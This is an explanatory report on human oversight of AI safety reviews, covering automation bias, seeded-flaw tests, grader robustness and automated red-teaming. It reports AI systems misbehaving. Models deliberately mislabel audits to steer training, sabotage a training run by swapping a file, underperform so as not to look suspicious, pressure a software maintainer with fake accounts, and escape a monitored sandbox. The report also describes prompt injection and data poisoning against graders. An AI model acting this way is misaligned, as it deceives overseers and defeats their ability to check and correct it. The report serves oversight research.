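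People were much less accurate with a model's help on the questions that model got wrong. Their accuracy on Sonnet's wrong answers was 36.7 per cent without help and 20.6 per cent with Sonnet's candidate answers. On Gemini's, it was 36.2 per cent without help and 21.8 per cent with Gemini's smaller questions. The averages barely changed because accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively, on the questions the models got right. People were also less likely to recognise detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent when they had help. They identified 89.7 per cent of these plans unaided, 81.2 per cent with the candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with the smaller questions.

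The figures for Sonnet imply that its candidate answers raised the correlation between human and model errors from about 0.39 to about 0.62. The correlation between Sonnet and Gemini is also roughly 0.62, so the assisted committee was no more independent of Sonnet than another company's model was.

These comparisons are observational, so they don't isolate the effect of the help, and differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the drop. The assistants also worked without web search, while the models used for comparison had it on two of the datasets. This difference may have contributed to a 26-point fall on one set of factual questions when raters saw the candidate answers. Still, human corrections fell by a similar amount with two models and two kinds of help.

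Combining the finished answers didn't recover much of the potential gain either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source. Most of their rules took the human answer when the model seemed unsure or the human seemed surer. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A rule based on confidence also never sends people the answers that a model gets confidently wrong.

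A safety review can partly avoid this problem because it doesn't always have to choose between two answers. Reviewers can investigate whenever either the person or the model raises an alarm. This rule keeps every danger the person spotted and doesn't require estimating who is right, but it produces more false alarms. It works for grading outputs but helps less with combining the evidence, where the reviewers have to reach one verdict.

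### Omission, commission and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output. A safety reviewer who assumes every unflagged transcript is harmless risks an error of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting an AI summary that presents runs that failed for technical reasons as evidence that a model is weak.

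Psychologists first studied both errors in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it did worse at monitoring than people who didn't. They missed events that the computer did not flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments they knew to be accurate.

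Professional pilots made the same errors in an earlier study, *Automation bias: Decision making and performance in high-tech cockpits* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they often remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. So when a reviewer honestly reports having checked something, that is weak evidence that they did.

Complacency, a narrower problem than automation bias, means not monitoring the machine closely enough, usually because other work competes for attention. Someone with automation bias may look carefully and still accept the machine's output. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found them in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation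 bias. Giving reviewers more time would help with complacency but might do little for someone who has already accepted the machine's assessment of the evidence.

Relying on a machine is often justified. If a grader has passed a good validation test, accepting its verdicts without rereading every transcript may be the best use of a reviewer's time, even though the reviewer will sometimes share its mistakes. One shared mistake doesn't prove automation bias. A reviewer is biased if they don't check more closely when the grader is less reliable, for example on a new kind of output that the validation didn't cover.

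Deferring to a model can defeat the purpose of a second opinion, even when the deference is justified. A rater who is right 62 per cent of the time will give more correct answers by deferring to a model that is right 65 per cent of the time. But a rater who always defers catches none of the model's errors. A developer that wants a check on the model therefore has to tell reviewers to report their own findings, even when they expect the model to be right more often.

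Skill doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. With the aid, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers. Six readers is a small sample, and reading mammograms differs from reviewing safety reports. But skilled readers should add the most on difficult cases, and a safety review would want its best people for the same kind of case.

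Requarth also points out that an expert can reject every suggestion a machine makes and still think about the problem as the machine framed it. In a review, this could happen before anyone discusses a verdict. An AI summary that opens with cyber results may lead people to spend the meeting on cyber risk, even if they dispute each of its findings.

Some evidence suggests that expertise helps people keep checking an AI's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. A company on a fast release schedule may mistake this slowness for poor performance.

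### Checking without finding out

People can also do a lot of checking without learning what they need to know. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing coding agents whose work contained a defect that produced no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

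*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes between how much oversight people think they exercise, what they actually do, and whether their actions could reveal the fault. The last is the hardest to observe from outside. A log recording that a safety reviewer opened 40 transcripts and ran six tests does not show that any of the tests could have found the problem.

Mental shortcuts explain part of automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers in one study treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. These shortcuts save time and often work, but an AI-written safety report will nearly always have fluent prose and citations, whether or not it is right.

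AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions on which the researchers had arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. Compared with people without AI, they answered more questions and were nearly twice as confident, but were right about a third as often.

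The experiments used only wrong advice, so they show how people respond to an AI's mistakes, not whether AI helps on average. The result still matters for a safety review, where "I don't know" is sometimes the correct finding. OpenAI has treated models as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. That precaution depends on reviewers who will admit that the evidence is inconclusive.

### A coin toss that decided expert judgements

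Most of this research uses questions with right answers, but many questions in a safety review have none. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tests whether experts keep control of decisions on which competent people can reasonably differ. The study is a randomised trial, so it supports firmer conclusions about cause than the comparisons by Shi and colleagues do. It comes from Anthropic, which makes the agent used in the trial.

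The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative and spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had improved farms' productivity and recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or end it.

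The work involved four analytical decisions before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
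| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

For each participant and each decision, a coin toss set which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, under instructions not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants didn't know the agent's view had been assigned. For each decision, the study compared participants whose agents favoured opposite options, so an agent with no influence would have matched its participant's choice half the time.

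On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, so the coin toss moved the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and was not statistically significant. But the earlier choices shaped the results that participants then had to interpret. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned views on those four decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

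Participants' accounts of their work gave little sign of this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. People who record the reasons for their judgement in a safety review could likewise be repeating the AI's reasons.

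The coin toss directly tests whether the human is making the decision, and most of these experts' choices changed with it. The trial therefore shows a loss of independence, which can happen without any loss of accuracy. It does not show that participants chose badly, because both options were defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues also do not establish whether the agent persuaded participants or whether they just went along with it.

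The participants may have been easier to influence than a company's senior safety staff would be. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. The researchers also used a single task with invented data, and they registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. However, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

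Ordinary agents have preferences even when no one has assigned them a view. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran an agent without an assigned view, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If several review teams consult the same model, their agreement may therefore reflect the model's preferences. An outside reviewer who uses the developer's own model could reach the developer's conclusion for the same reason, without noticing.

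People also follow AI advice that steers them to a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options for an everyday decision before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer that option by roughly five to eight, and at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful.

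However, the case for keeping AI out of the work altogether is weak. According to IT之家, in the farming study, 55 per cent of the analyses people did without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. An AI reviewer can therefore greatly reduce ordinary mistakes while also taking over the choices that determine the result. A developer needs ways to use AI to reduce mistakes while leaving those choices to people.

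### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to have people judge before they see the AI's view. In the farming trial, the agent stated its preference first in 77 per cent of decisions, often before the participant seemed to have formed any view. Taking a position first gave participants only a little protection. When the agent opposed a position they had already taken, they switched 60 per cent of the time. Opposition made a switch 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did.

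These participants had only mentioned a view in conversation, when they chose to, so the trial did not test a formal rule. A safety review could require reviewers to write down a verdict before they see the AI's assessment, and keep both that verdict and the final one. If a reviewer then drops an objection, someone else can still investigate it. Reading the evidence unaided takes time, so the rule is more practical for a sample of transcripts or the main claims of a risk report than for everything.

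Withholding the AI's confidence is easier but doesn't seem to be enough. Shi and colleagues hid Sonnet's confidence and showed its candidate answers in random order to stop raters from deferring to its top answer, but human corrections still fell. When the top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on one set of questions about lying and 16 per cent on the emotional conversations. The study had no version that displayed the confidence, so hiding it may have prevented a larger drop.

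Showing reviewers only the evidence, without the AI's verdict, may work better. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work on fact-checking in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's conclusion. For a safety review, an AI could find the 20 most relevant transcripts and leave people to draw the conclusions. The AI's selection would still influence the result, so reviewers would also need some transcripts drawn at random.

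Warnings have not worked well. Requarth describes research in which people wrote essays with biased automatic suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the suggestions, and telling them about the bias beforehand or afterwards did not prevent the shift. Financial incentives work somewhat better. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants followed the AI less and were right more often, although they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. In the 1998 cockpit study, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

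Airports use another method to keep people alert. Software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. Supervisors learn what share of these images each screener catches. The test images also make targets more common, which helps because people often miss rare ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

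A seeded-flaw test would do the same for a safety review. Staff could plant a result that doesn't support the claim it accompanies, or count failed runs as evidence of a weak model, and then see whether reviewers notice. They should plant mainly flaws that the AI reviewer misses, because a person adds nothing by catching the rest. The test should measure the share of the AI's misses that the person catches under normal working conditions, with the AI's assessment at hand.

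Tests with planted flaws give only rough catch rates unless they are large. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. An airport can test a screener many times a week, but a company might produce only a few full risk reports a year. The company could pool results across reviewers or plant flaws in smaller pieces of work, such as the interpretation of a single test. It would also have to remove every planted flaw before anyone made a real decision.

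When a case has no clearly right answer, a developer could use a coin toss, as the farming trial did, to decide whether each reviewer sees an AI assessment arguing for release or one arguing against it, both based on the same evidence. The gap between the two groups' verdicts would measure how far the AI assessment, rather than the reviewers' own judgment, determined the verdicts. The developer would have to use a past or invented case and tell the reviewers about the exercise afterwards.

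Another approach is to ask people fewer questions and choose them better. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, worked out which parts of a judgement to send to a person when an AI has already assessed them all. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking about one part is

β² × Var(H⊥),

where H⊥ is the portion of the human's judgement that the AI's scores cannot predict, Var is how much that portion varies from case to case, and β is how strongly it affects the final result. A large gap between the human and the AI isn't enough to justify asking. If an AI always scores one part two points too high, the developer can subtract two. A person is worth more where the AI gives nearly every case the same score and people see real differences.

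Tan and colleagues applied this method to reviews of up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human judgements on three of ten aspects, such as the rigour of the evidence or the clarity of the writing, predicted the reviewers' average score about as well as judgements on all ten. The reduction in human work may be smaller in practice, because they used an AI to extract the human judgements from existing reviews. They also treated the reviewers' scores as the correct answer, which a safety review can't do when the experts disagree. But the method gives a developer a reason to concentrate people on a few parts of the case instead of asking them to approve everything.

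### Keeping reviewers able to judge

All these remedies assume that people can still do the work without help. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations without the AI before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed, but the comparison covered only a few months on either side.

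Safety reviewers could lose skill in the same way, or might never acquire it. A new employee who has only read AI summaries of transcripts hasn't learned what an unflagged failure looks like. The remedy is to have people regularly do some reviews without AI, including grading raw transcripts and writing their own interpretation of a test. The developer can also use these exercises to measure how well reviewers perform without AI. If they catch many more planted flaws alone than with the AI's assessment, the problem is automation bias. If they catch few either way, the developer needs to train or replace them.

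Practice takes a lot of time, and its value depends on what the developer expects people to do. The developer has little reason to keep everyone skilled at grading cyber exploits, because a machine can confirm whether an attack worked. Skill at interpreting surprising results is more worth maintaining, because people must do that work if the automated reviewer turns out to be unreliable, and by then it would be too late to start training them.

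### Can a nominal check be worse than none?

A human check that adds nothing still takes time, and it can also do harm. Suppose a grader misses 10 per cent of dangerous outputs. The developer adds a human reviewer, expecting them to catch half of the grader's misses, and then loosens the grader to reduce false alarms. The grader now misses 16 per cent, and the developer expects 8 per cent to get past both. If the reviewer defers to the grader and catches only a fifth of its misses, 12.8 per cent get through, which is more than the 10 per cent that got through before the human was added.

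What a human adds can also be lost without anyone changing a setting. A board may ask fewer questions because experts have signed the report, while the experts rely on the board to stop anything truly dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of AI output push reviewers towards rubber-stamping, and they quote an AI company acknowledging that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". A signature given this way falsely reassures outsiders and can leave the nominal overseer with the blame.

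People can also make a result worse by overruling a machine that was right. In the complementarity study, always replacing Sonnet's answer with the unaided committee's would have lowered accuracy, because it would have introduced an error on 15.5 per cent of all questions and corrected one on only 12.7 per cent. Committees that had help from the AI still scored slightly below Sonnet working alone. If human reviewers can clear outputs that a grader has flagged, they may mistakenly let through dangers that the grader had caught.

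Defenders of human checks can answer that most of this harm comes from overestimating the check. A developer could keep the grader as strict as before and let people add alarms but not cancel them without a second opinion. Even a weak reviewer could then only increase the number of dangers caught, although the false alarms would take up staff time.

They can also point out that a person who approves nearly everything may still stop a release when something is obviously wrong, and that a company that removes the role may struggle to restore it. This is a good argument for keeping someone who can block a release, but not for counting that person as a safeguard against subtle failures, which reviewers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed while actively checking. Until a developer has measured how many of the AI's misses its reviewers catch, it should estimate the risk as if they caught none.

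## Graders under pressure from the model, outsiders and the developer

Validating a grader shows the developer how often it errs on transcripts like those in the sample. The developer learns much less about how the grader handles transcripts that somebody has chosen or altered to get a wrong verdict. A grader can have high average accuracy without being *adversarially robust*, which means staying accurate on those transcripts. Suppose a grader catches 99 of every 100 dangerous outputs, and someone with 100 versions of the same dangerous output can see which ones pass. If the grader's misses are independent, the chance at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A version that works once will probably work again, because the developer runs the same grader everywhere.

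A robustness figure means little without a description of the attacker, including how many attempts they get and what they know about the grading criteria. In a deployment safety review, the attacker may be the model under test or an outsider. The developer can also bias its own grader towards a wrong verdict, often unintentionally.

### A model that recognises the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests some frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. It can spoil a review even if every grade is correct, because the grader scores the model's behaviour in the test, and the model may behave differently in use.

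The 96 per cent counts runs in which the model raised the possibility, and doesn't show that it behaved differently as a result. A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, includes a figure that bears more directly on behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to review transcripts from its automated audits. In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

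*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences, so the direction of the effect matters. There is some evidence for each. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in a staged scenario rose from 0 to about 7 per cent when Anthropic researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, so the model had looked safer than it was.

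AISI (2026) investigated the opposite case, a July incident involving real people. During a cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A reviewer who dismissed the behaviour as an artefact of the test would also have dismissed the July incident.

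Developers can check how realistic their tests look. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary use. A much higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they look contrived. A low rate is weaker evidence that they look realistic, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. That evidence is becoming weaker still as models do more reasoning without writing it down. According to ifeng's account of the AISI study, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

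Reading a model's internal activity can reveal awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that such readings can reflect the format of a prompt instead. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A review needs to allow that answer, which an automated pipeline can't give if it must always return a score.

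### A model that plays to its grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader's scores as the reward. A model can do well in this training by following what the grader rewards instead of what the developer intends. Its outputs look the same as an obedient model's as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish the two kinds of model.

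The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

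| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The design rules out some simpler explanations. Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preference in the training documents because stating it in the prompt might have looked like a test. They gave the leadership the opposite preference because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference inferred that everyone else shared it.

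A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, produced the same pattern. The grader's influence on harmless matters of coding style also grew over the training run, though less clearly on some tests than on others. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

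The 87 per cent is not an estimate of how often a released model would break a promise, because the versions tested had no safety training and the researchers had altered what those versions knew about the grader. The result matters more for interpreting good scores, since a model that is honest because the grader rewards honesty can score as well as one that would be honest anyway, and a more accurate grader would not distinguish between them.

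A model that tailors its answers to whoever scores it can do so with a human grader too. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A person who looked only at the score would have found nothing odd, but the unauthorised access would have been visible in the access log.

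### When a label has consequences

Graders are models as well, and their verdicts can change depending on the consequences. Lynch and colleagues tested this with 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to help an operator with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judge only had to label whether the model had followed the operator's instructions, so the correct answer was always no.

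The prompt told each judge that its developer would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4 per cent. When the prompt instead attached the same consequence to the compliant label, the rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 per cent. The transcripts and correct labels were the same in both conditions. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged that the model had refused, then gave the effect on training as their reason for the false label.

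Ordinary validation could easily miss this, because a developer that happened to test Opus 4.8 under the reversed condition would have rated it an excellent grader.

Lynch and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first was a stricter rubric, which stated that an ethical refusal still counts as non-compliance. It cut Mythos Preview's false labels to 6.7 per cent, but the model returned no valid label in 75.6 per cent of calls, mostly because it declined to give one. The second kept the original rubric and added an explicit option to decline. Claude judges mostly declined, but false labels still ranged from 4.4 per cent of calls for Mythos Preview to 26.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. If the developer sends a refusal to label to a person, it is much less dangerous than a false label, but it is just as dangerous if the software drops it from the average.

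The problem also appeared when an AI agent ran a whole audit and labelled the result at the end. When the truthful label carried the consequence, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its audits, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. One of Opus 4.6's reports accurately described a refusal and then labelled it compliant. Anyone who read the report would have noticed the error, but a dashboard that collected only labels would have shown the result as compliant.

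The scenarios were staged, and the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important. Models from other companies gave false labels in 1.1 to 14.4 per cent of the single-call tests, but they might do worse on cases closer to their own training. The prompt also stated the consequence outright, which a real pipeline doesn't have to do. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often graders mislabel real transcripts, but it shows that some graders change a factual answer because of how it will be used. Here, the change protected behaviour many people would approve of. The same grader might do this in a release review if it were told that its label would delay or alter a model.

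### Text planted by outsiders

A transcript often contains text that neither the developer nor the model wrote, such as web pages, files or messages from users. A grader has to read this text as evidence but may follow instructions hidden in it. An outsider who wanted a dangerous model released, or a competitor's safe model delayed, could try to exploit this weakness.

Models are getting better at resisting planted instructions. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external benchmark of such attacks by the company Gray Swan. But a good rank on a general benchmark doesn't show how often planted text would change the verdicts of a developer's own grader, and even a low rate can be too high. If planted text has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working in each transcript, someone who plants it in 1,000 transcripts has a 63 per cent chance of changing at least one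 verdict. One changed verdict may not affect an average score, but it matters if that transcript contains the only sign of a serious failure.

Outsiders can also try to influence a grader before the review begins. Anthropic has studied when an attacker can plant a hidden weakness in a safety classifier by corrupting its training data, without outside testing finding it. Reading more transcripts would be a poor defence, because the classifier behaves normally on nearly all of them. The developer would do better to control who can change the training data.

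### Choosing the best score

A developer can mislead itself with honest tests and an unbiased grader. Suppose it compares 100 candidate versions of a model that are all equally safe, and each safety score has a standard error of 2 points. Some candidates will score too high by luck, and the developer picks the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the winner's score is too high on average by

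σ × m_n,

where σ is the standard error and m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 candidates, m_n is about 2.51, so the winner looks about 5 points safer than it is.

| Candidates compared | Average overstatement of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

Real candidates differ in safety, so choosing the one with the best score also tends to select a safer model. If their true safety varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the measurement error, the top scorer of 100 will score about 7 points above the average, and about half of that lead will come from a real difference in safety.

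The developer can remove this bias by testing the winner again on fresh material and reporting only the new score. This works only if the developer accepts the new score, whatever it is. Retesting the top ten and choosing the best again brings back some of the bias.

A fresh test with the same grader doesn't help when a candidate wins by exploiting that grader. Suppose one of the 100 equally safe candidates has learned a style of answer that makes the grader add 10 points. It will almost always win, and will do just as well in the retest. To find the problem, the developer needs a different kind of measurement. Replacing the grader with a person would help if the person doesn't share its weakness, but if human grades vary more, they would make the bias from luck worse. With a standard error of 4 points, luck makes the winner of 100 look 10 points too safe.

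Developers can also choose which tests and testers count. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the headline results depend on Anthropic's internal frameworks and on configurations that are not publicly available. It adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google on some points. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic kept a new model from AISI's pre-release tests after the July incident. The break was not permanent, since AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before release. A company may have good security reasons for withholding a model, but outsiders can't tell whether it acted for those reasons or to avoid an unwelcome result.

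### Whether people should hold what others can manipulate

These pressures are an argument for keeping people in charge of the parts of a review that are exposed to them. People should judge a part if somebody has a reason and an opportunity to push its verdict the wrong way, an automated grader might give in, a person would resist better, and no defence without people would work as well.

There is a clear motive to bias most of the review. A developer gains from releasing a model, and training can favour models that please graders. Bias can affect how people interpret results and combine evidence as well as how they grade, and a flattering account of a bad result does as much damage as a false grade. Purely mechanical steps, such as adding up scores that someone has already checked, are less of a concern.

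There is also good evidence that automated reviewers can fail under pressure. Besides the mislabelling, ifeng reports a simulation in which AISI had models try to break out of a restricted computer environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

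The claim that people resist pressure better than models do is the weakest part of the argument. In its favour, eWeek reports that a person rejected Mythos 5's malicious code despite the fake accounts. An attacker can also practise thousands of times on a publicly available model, but not on a particular human reviewer. However, that rejection is a single case, and the experts in the farming trial mostly followed whichever view their AI agent had been assigned.

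People inside a company also face commercial pressure that a grader doesn't. Their colleagues want to ship the product, and their pay or promotion may depend on its release. A vague standard makes it easier to give in to that pressure. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's documentation of its newest models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and judged that close calls about its risk thresholds come down to "vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of those decisions were right but disputes one about AI autonomy. The dispute isn't evidence that money influenced the decision, but it shows how hard it would be for an outsider to find out.

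People are also far too slow to do all the checking themselves. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years.

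Some defences need few people, such as using graders from several companies. The mislabelling results support this, since the models that did worst were all from one family. Using several companies' graders helps less against errors that their models share, and it helps only if one grader's alarm is enough to start an investigation. A majority vote among three Claude models would have confirmed many of the false labels.

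Keeping the criteria secret makes it harder for a model to tailor its output to them, but capable models look for them. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. A developer therefore has to change its hidden criteria regularly and protect them as carefully as passwords. It should also avoid telling a grader what its labels are for, although a model may guess.

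Deterministic checks, in which ordinary code tests a fixed condition, are the strongest defence where they apply, because argument can't change their results. In another staged scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that a training run it objected to would have no effect, and then reported success. The software had loaded the replacement without comparing it with the approved file. A simple comparison would have exposed the swap without a human or AI reviewer. In Anthropic's real incidents, the models had internet access because of a misconfiguration that a routine connection test could have caught. But deterministic checks can't determine whether a persuasive answer is manipulative, and a model can defeat them if it can change their code.

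These defences greatly reduce how much grading people need to do, but people still have to make decisions such as which graders to combine, what to hide from them and what to do when a check and a grader disagree. A person making these decisions can ask for the raw logs or order a new test, instead of judging only what the model or developer has supplied. Even an unanswered request can be informative. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which the company found while gathering files to share with METR.

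The best grader is someone who doesn't gain from the release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test models during training for reward-seeking and evaluation awareness, and check whether the company's monitors catch deception. They would depend on the company for access, which would give it some influence over them. A contract that fixes their access before anyone knows the results would reduce that influence, because the company could not shut them out over a bad one.

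## What automated red-teaming does better than people, and what it leaves to them

A grader can only score behaviour that a test has brought out. Red-teamers try to bring out bad behaviour, and AI models now do much of this work. The models try far more attacks than people can, and in recent comparisons they succeeded more often. But people still choose what the models look for. In one audit with a known answer, a person also caught two saboteurs that the automated auditor's report had missed.

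### How an automated audit works

Ethan Perez and colleagues pioneered the use of one language model to attack another in 2022. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in early systems, attackers trained by reinforcement learning often succeeded but kept repeating nearly the same attack, while attackers that only followed a prompt produced varied attacks that seldom worked. OpenAI still had outside experts red-team its o1 models. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how the company can reuse data from such campaigns in automated tests of later models.

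Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a good example of current systems. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders would regard its results as neutral. The latest version is 3.0.

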